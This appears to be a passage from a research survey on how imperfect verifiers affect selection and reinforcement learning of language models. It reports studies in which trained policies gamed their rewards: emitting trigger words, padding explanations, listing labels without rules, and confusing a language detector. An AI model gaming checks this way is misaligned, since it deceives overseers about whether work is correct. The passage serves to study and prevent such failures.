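A program with the same mistake as solution A passes the first three tests, because no number below 15 is a multiple of both 3 and 5. Any test with *n* at 15 or above would catch the mistake. Choosing such a test takes some of the same reasoning as writing the program correctly, unless the tester tries many values and happens to include one.

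In 2023, a project called EvalPlus expanded the tests for HumanEval, then a popular set of programming problems, by a factor of 80. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered models' scores by up to 28.9%, because the original tests had let incorrect programs pass. They also report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong, and adding tests doesn't help if their expected outputs come from a faulty solution.

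In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied what happens when a model is rewarded for passing weak tests. MBPP is a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 per problem. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the added ones. The experiment used five random starting points and ran for 400 training steps.

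Many programs passed the original tests but failed the added ones, which raised the first copy's reward by 8.37 percentage points. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of these cases, using rules that people had checked, and found that about 48% of the programs were wrong. In the other cases, the program wasn't clearly at fault, so even a hundred tests don't reliably show whether a program is correct.

This did surprisingly little harm. The copy trained with the added tests scored only 0.20 points higher on new problems, and the analysis found that a difference of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and the share of rewards going to them didn't grow during training. The model apparently kept making its old mistakes and was rewarded for them, without learning to seek out weak tests. Two other small models gave similar results. A larger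 model or a longer run might behave differently, especially if the model finds an error in the tests that it can exploit repeatedly.

Tests for larger programs also miss mistakes. Rajan's 2026 audit, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, covered two collections of tasks in which an AI agent has to repair real software. For at least a quarter of the tasks examined, someone trying to fool the tests could find a wrong repair that passed. Language models wrote extra tests to catch such repairs, but more than half of these tests wrongly rejected the correct repair.

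The program that runs the tests can itself be faulty. Ray (2026), *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, describes a small trial in which a deliberately careless checker accepted all 16 wrong programs. It gave credit for printing the expected answer and used only tests that the solver could see. A stricter checker, which used hidden tests and required the function to return the right value, rejected them all. Hidden tests stop a program from passing by storing the expected answers, but they cover only a sample of the possible inputs.

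### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification covers every input. For the counting program, the claim to prove is that for every *n*,

⌊*n*/3⌋ + ⌊*n*/5⌋ − ⌊*n*/15⌋ = the number of integers from 1 to *n* that 3 or 5 divides,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The left side is what the program computes, and the right side is the specification. If Lean accepts a proof, no value of *n* can make the program fail, provided that the formal version describes the real program accurately and that the compiler and computer work properly.

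Engineers can now do this for parts of widely used software. In *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, the company Runtime Verification describes its work on Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Its engineers translate existing Rust code into Lean with software tools, state the properties the code should have, and use AI to look for proofs. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so the engineers don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. Where the tools can't handle a piece of code, the engineers write a substitute model and add checks that tie it to the original. The model could still differ from the real code despite these checks.

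Writing a specification sometimes takes less work than writing the program, though the usual objection, which Wentworth raised about a contractor's code, is that it can take just as much. The counting program's specification only defines what to count, and someone could write it without knowing how to correct for the overlap. Con-leche's specification is also much simpler than its code, though it relies on an earlier mathematical model of Lean's logic.

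Other specifications are long. Buzzard gives two examples from mathematics, where the formal statement serves as the specification. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. An AI system has proved the formal statement of the classification, but Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the statement isn't false, but the statement could still be true and differ slightly from the intended one.

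People also may not know exactly what they want from software until they see it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite seL4, a formally verified core for operating systems, whose developers had to revise the specification many times to match the behaviour they intended. Engineers can reduce the work by proving only selected properties, such as that a program never reads outside its own memory, but such a proof doesn't show that the program's answers are right. They can also reuse definitions. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was quick to vet partly because mathematicians had already built and reviewed the theory it relies on.

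The objection is strongest for new, loosely described tasks and weakest where a short description defines what counts as correct. Even a specification as long as the program can be useful if different people write the two, because a mistake in either will usually make the program and specification disagree. The specification is less useful if one model writes both.

Formal checking moves the reasoning to finding the proof and to stating the problem, which requires working out what the question means. AI can now do much of the work of finding proofs, and it can attempt to state the problem. But if a model misreads the divisibility problem as including zero, it could write a program that returns 48, a specification that requires 48, and a valid proof that the program meets the specification. To find the mistake, someone would have to go back to the question and notice the word "positive".

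## What happens when answers are selected or trained to satisfy a verifier?

Developers usually measure a verifier's error rates on a fixed collection of answers. Selection and training then remove the wrong answers that the verifier catches, so the wrong answers that remain are increasingly the ones it misses.

### Selecting from mostly wrong answers

Suppose 5% of a model's answers to a hard question are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so 45 of the 140 accepted answers, or 32%, are correct. Accepted answers are about six times as likely to be correct as the model's answers overall, but about two in three are still wrong.

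Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how far selection can go with an imperfect verifier. They compared best-of-N with rejection sampling, which draws answers one at a time and returns the first whose score passes a threshold. If a share π of the model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts a share *T* of correct answers and a share *F* of wrong ones, then for rejection sampling

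accuracy = *T*π / (*T*π + *F*(1 − π)).

This is the general form of the calculation above. The denominator is the chance that an answer passes, so in the example the system draws about seven answers for each one it returns.

A stricter threshold lowers both *T* and *F*, and accuracy improves if the ratio *T*/*F* rises. The ratio in the example is 9. If a stricter threshold accepted 50% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, the ratio would be 50. Accuracy would rise to 72%, and the system would need about 29 draws. As the threshold gets stricter still, the ratio approaches some limit *s*, and accuracy approaches

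ceiling = *s*π / (*s*π + 1 − π).

To reach 90% on this question, *s* would have to be 171. The ceiling disappears only if some correct answers get a score that no wrong answer gets. Best-of-N approaches the same ceiling as N grows, but rejection sampling generally gets close to it with fewer samples.

The ceiling on best-of-N accuracy depends entirely on the answers the verifier scores highest, which are a small part of any ordinary accuracy test. Dorner and colleagues prove that results with a few samples can't reveal this ceiling. Two verifiers can give nearly the same accuracy up to any chosen N, yet end at 0% and 100% as N increases further. In one of their experiments, a small model answered a question from GSM8K, and several verifiers selected about equally well from up to three samples, but their results diverged with more samples.

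Accuracy can even fall as N grows, but only if the answers with the very highest scores are less likely to be correct than those with slightly lower scores. This was presumably true of Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, whose selections got worse beyond about 400 samples.

### Training with random errors

The simplest way to model a faulty reward in training is to assume that its errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Let *a* be the false positive rate and *b* the false negative rate. A wrong answer then gets an average reward of *a*, and a correct one gets 1 − *b*. In a single formula,

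average reward = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *r*\*,

where *r*\* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so the constant *a* cancels out. What remains is the true reward multiplied by

*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

*J* is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a coin toss. If *J* is negative, the verifier rewards wrong answers more than right ones on average. Many developers divide the signal by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes its size but not its direction.

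Gupta and Joshi report error rates that Cai and colleagues (2025) measured for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 |

If these errors were random, each training step with the language model would carry about 56% as much signal as a step with the rules. Training would be slower but would still move towards correct answers.

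Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this result for the group-based method that DeepSeek-AI used. They follow *p*, the share of a policy's answers to a question that are wrong. In the simplest case it changes at the rate

−η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only *J* can change the sign of this expression. If *J* is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, however small *J* is. If it is negative, they take over. Random errors therefore affect the rate of learning but not its "fate". The expression is also zero when *p* is 1, because a policy that never answers a question correctly has no correct answer to reinforce.

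To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and randomly flipped the results of the checks. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

| *J* | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
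| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. But the noisier runs were still behind when training ended after 1,410 steps, so the results don't show that a noisy run would eventually catch up. The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 also suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives, a difference that *J* doesn't capture.

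### A reassuring experiment

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report that training can tolerate a lot of this noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on the MBPP programming problems. The answers to each question formed a group, and in the main experiment they inverted every test result in some groups, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. With correct results, the trained model's average score was 0.890. The score stayed within 1 point of that when they inverted up to 20% of the groups, but it fell by 2 points at 30% and much further at 40%. These measurements are imprecise, and the true effect at 20% could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

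Inverting a whole group does so little harm because the average advantage shrinks but keeps its sign. Each inversion reverses the sign of every advantage, so the −1, +1, +1 and −1 of solutions A to D become +1, −1, −1 and +1. If this happens 20% of the time, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its original size, which is also the value of *J* when both error rates are 20%. The errors are drawn afresh each time the question comes up, so they largely cancel out over many steps.

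Errors in individual answers seemed to do more harm than errors that affected whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of individual results, the best scores were 0.854 and 0.864, compared with about 0.89 when they inverted 10% of groups. They ran most of these settings only once or twice. Gupta and Joshi describe a larger failure in another study, where Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had inverted rewards, even though *J* was 0.4 and the theory therefore predicts only slower learning.

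Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the verifier kept rising. Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. There was only one run with each verifier, so the experiment can't show exactly what went wrong. Still, this part of the study is closest to how people use model verifiers, and its results are much less reassuring than those with random errors.

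### Errors that a policy can find and repeat

Real verifiers' errors often depend on what the answer contains. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call these errors systematic in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer, and added errors of their choice to the program's verdicts. Training with an accurate verifier raised the share of problems the models solved from about 20% to about 90%.

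Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, as random errors did. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. One of the two models learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the program that identified the language. Both then learned arithmetic.

Systematic false positives were worse. When the verifier accepted answers that were close to the right value, almost every answer passed by about step 50. The policy then had nothing more to learn from the rewards, and its accuracy levelled off below what an accurate verifier would have produced. Accepting errors on only one side of the right value reduced false positives but made the outcome worse, probably because it pushed the policy towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

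In other runs, the verifier accepted any response that contained a certain word. For one model, Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with an accurate verifier, 64.3% when the word was a polite opening, and 0.6% when it was the name of a programming language. When trained with the polite opening, the model began with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. It wrote what looked like a program, followed by an invented output, when the word was the programming language's name.

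Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that an accurate verifier would have given the responses containing it. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, so that correct ones have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If three correct responses and one wrong one contain the trigger, its conditional advantage is +0.5. If one correct response and three wrong ones contain it, the value is −0.5. Common triggers tended to produce a plateau when this value was positive and a collapse when it was negative. Rare triggers with a negative value usually disappeared, because the rewards for correct answers discouraged them.

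A collapse could therefore begin with a very low false positive rate. The rate rises during training as the policy produces the trigger more often, and *J* is zero or less once nearly every wrong answer passes. The value of *J* at the start of training is thus a poor predictor of a collapse.

Egashira and colleagues had put errors in the program they used. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), by Helff and colleagues, describes a similar failure with a checker that did exactly what its designers had written, according to Gupta and Joshi. The task was to find a general rule that explained some examples, but the checker tested only whether the response gave each example the right label. After reinforcement learning, models often listed the labels without finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard problems. The checker's reward and the true reward diverged after about 250 steps. A stricter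 check, which also required the rule to work on an equivalent version of the problem, prevented this divergence.

### The same error rates with different outcomes

Gupta and Joshi find that most of the disagreements in the 58 studies they survey disappear once the type of verifier error is taken into account, which may explain why these results seem to conflict. They conclude that the most important factor is whether the policy can find an error and repeat it, and that how often the error occurs at the start matters less. Random errors mostly just slow learning, because the policy can't make them more likely by changing how it writes an answer. False positives that the policy can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse.

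The verifier from the start of this section accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its *J* is 0.8. If its errors are random, the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that the policy will eventually answer correctly every time. If the same wrong answers pass every time, however, they receive the same reward as correct answers, so training doesn't favour correct answers over them. Dorner and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises its reward while staying as close as possible to the original model ends up producing the same mix of answers as rejection sampling. Starting from 5% accuracy, it would reach 32% and stay there.

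The divisibility problem can produce both a plateau and a collapse. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the verifier looks only for a subtraction and accepts every solution containing one. At first, 50% of the policy's solutions are correct, 45% forget the overlap like solution A, and 5% subtract the wrong number. The verifier accepts only a tenth of the wrong solutions, and its *J* is 0.9. Training removes the solutions that forget the overlap. If the other solutions keep their proportions, 91% are now correct. All the remaining wrong solutions pass, so *J* is zero and learning stops.

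The same verifier rejects the right solution to the earlier question about numbers that end in 3 or 5, because that question has no overlap to subtract. It accepts any solution that subtracts something. If the policy ever produces a solution that subtracts, training will make such solutions more common until the policy always gets the question wrong.

Some systematic errors, such as faulty reference answers, depend on the question and not on how the policy writes its answer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. The weak MBPP tests described in the previous section also did little harm, because the policy didn't learn to exploit them.

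Whether an error is exploited also depends on the policy. A weak model may never produce the response that triggers the error, and a model that rarely earns a reward legitimately has more to gain from a trick. Gupta and Joshi also warn that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Researchers often discover that a policy can exploit an error only by watching it happen, so the distinction explains past results well but is less useful to a developer, who needs to know beforehand.

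### An experiment with an exact reward for reasons

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tried to make that prediction. They chose authorisation policies, the rules that decide whether software may perform an action, because they needed a task where a program could score every part of an explanation exactly. Each case had ten features, such as the user's role, the tool and the destination of the data, which gave 124,416 possible cases. A model had to say whether the policy allowed or blocked an action and name the features responsible. With a limited number of cases, a program could find every smallest set of features that determined the decision.

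Suppose a policy blocks an action because the data is confidential and the destination is outside the company. An explanation that names only these two features scores 1. An explanation that names eight features, including these two, has perfect recall but 25% precision. The score combines precision and recall as F1 does, so the second explanation scores 0.4.

The researchers then made seven kinds of worse verifier, each with a fault that people might build into a real one. Before training, they gave each verifier explanations of known quality and measured its selection error, the chance that it preferred the worse of two explanations. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each verifier while the exact program scored every response in the background. The model's true score before this training was 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

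| Verifier that gave the reward | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only that no important feature is missing | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with a 15% chance | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Treats some similar features as the same | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
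| Uses an old policy with one rule missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the named features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

There were four outcomes:

- **Padding.** Neither of the first two faulty verifiers penalised irrelevant features, so the policy learned to name more of them. With the first, the verifier's score on new cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.
- **No signal.** Nearly every response gave the right decision, so the verifier that checked only the decision gave them all the same reward. In 137 of 150 steps, the policy had nothing to learn from.
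- **Dilution.** Random misreadings weakened the signal. A 5% chance of misreading did little damage, but 15% and 30% left the policy worse than before.
- **Little or no harm.** The last three verifiers often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and training depends mostly on the ranking.

The language model judge's initial scores were too generous, so the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. The audit found that the judge usually ranked explanations correctly, and the policy did about as well as with the exact reward. This was a single run, and the judge only had to identify which features an explanation named, while the program worked out which features mattered.

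Selection error alone doesn't predict the damage. The verifier that checked only the decision had by far the highest selection error, but it rarely affected training because it rarely distinguished between responses. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiply the selection error by the share of steps that carried any signal, which a short trial run can estimate:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a signal.

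β was 1.81 for verifiers that score explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that score them too low. Scoring too high can reward a bad habit that the policy can develop, while scoring too low mostly withholds rewards from good behaviour. The formula fits most runs well, but it predicts a loss of about 0.08 for the verifier that checked only the decision, when the actual loss was 0.16.

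The researchers found this formula after the first set of runs, so those runs can't test it. They then repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and other changes. The policy trained with the first faulty verifier did worse than the one trained with the exact reward in all ten repetitions, and clearly worse in seven. Generous verifiers again did more damage than harsh ones. The damage was smaller this time, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and five planned attempts to explain the difference failed.

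The experiment used models of about 4 billion parameters and one kind of task. An attempt to train on 14 real policies was uninformative because the policies were too easy. The audit also requires explanations of known quality. In this experiment, a program could determine that quality by checking every case. For a mathematical proof or medical advice, an expert would first have to do the reasoning needed to judge the explanation.

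### Gains from random rewards

A policy's scores can improve even when the reward contains no information about correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward has a *J* of zero, so the theory predicts no systematic learning. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the model.

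There are three main explanations. The original study attributed the gains to clipping, which limits how much a training step can change the policy and can reinforce whatever the model already does often. Qwen often solved problems by writing code. Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them exactly, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards causes Qwen to retrieve stored answers instead of using general reasoning.

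*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's. Gupta and Joshi report that it also found the effect of clipping too small to provide a signal and saw gains in other model families. The paper attributes the difference to how strong the model already is.

An October 2026 experiment makes it less likely that memorised training problems are the complete explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes training an early version of OLMo-2 on random text, with rewards decided by coin tosses. When the text came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the outcome was very different. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The training contained no mathematics problems and no information about correct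 answers, so it must have drawn out something the model could already do. Part of that could be as simple as showing its working or putting the answer where the instruction asks for it.

A model's improvement after training is weak evidence that the verifier can judge answers. A developer who trains Qwen2.5-Math with a poor verifier and sees a gain of 20 points on MATH-500 might have seen the same gain with random rewards. To show that the verifier helped, the developer needs to compare it with random rewards, preferably on several model families and on problems newer than the models. Rad and colleagues made this comparison. Random rewards raised their model's score by 0.6 points and correct rewards raised it by 8, so most of the difference between their verifiers probably reflects how informative the rewards were.

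### Ordinary answers and optimised answers

High accuracy on ordinary answers is also weak evidence that a verifier will stay accurate under selection or training. Many surface features correlate with correctness in a model's usual output, so a verifier can usually judge correctly by relying on them. Selection and training break that connection by favouring answers with the feature whether or not they are correct. The judges that accepted replies with no content in earlier experiments, and the step scorers that gave perfect rewards to an empty opening sentence, had performed well on ordinary solutions.

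Developers can look for such errors before training. Ray also found that the wrong answers a faulty checker accepts tend to fall into recognisable groups, which a simple search finds within a few attempts. Developers can use the results to decide what to repair, but the repairs cover only the errors the search has found. Gupta and Joshi describe how researchers retrained a judge on the meaningless inputs that had fooled it. This prevented every collapse the researchers had seen, but a new search still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

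Occasional access to an accurate verifier helps more reliably. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth training step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued kept improving. Preventing a collapse required using the accurate verifier at every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. This approach still requires a source of correct answers for the steps that use the accurate verifier.

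Optimisation is therefore a demanding test of whether a verifier reasons, because it changes the wording, format and source of the answers together, in whatever direction raises the score. A verifier may still pass without reasoning if a weak policy fails to find its errors, and one that writes out an analysis can fail, as Huang and colleagues' generative verifier did. But once training makes "33 + 20 − 5 = 48" common, a verifier that only looks for a subtraction will fail, while one that works out the overlap will still reject the answer.
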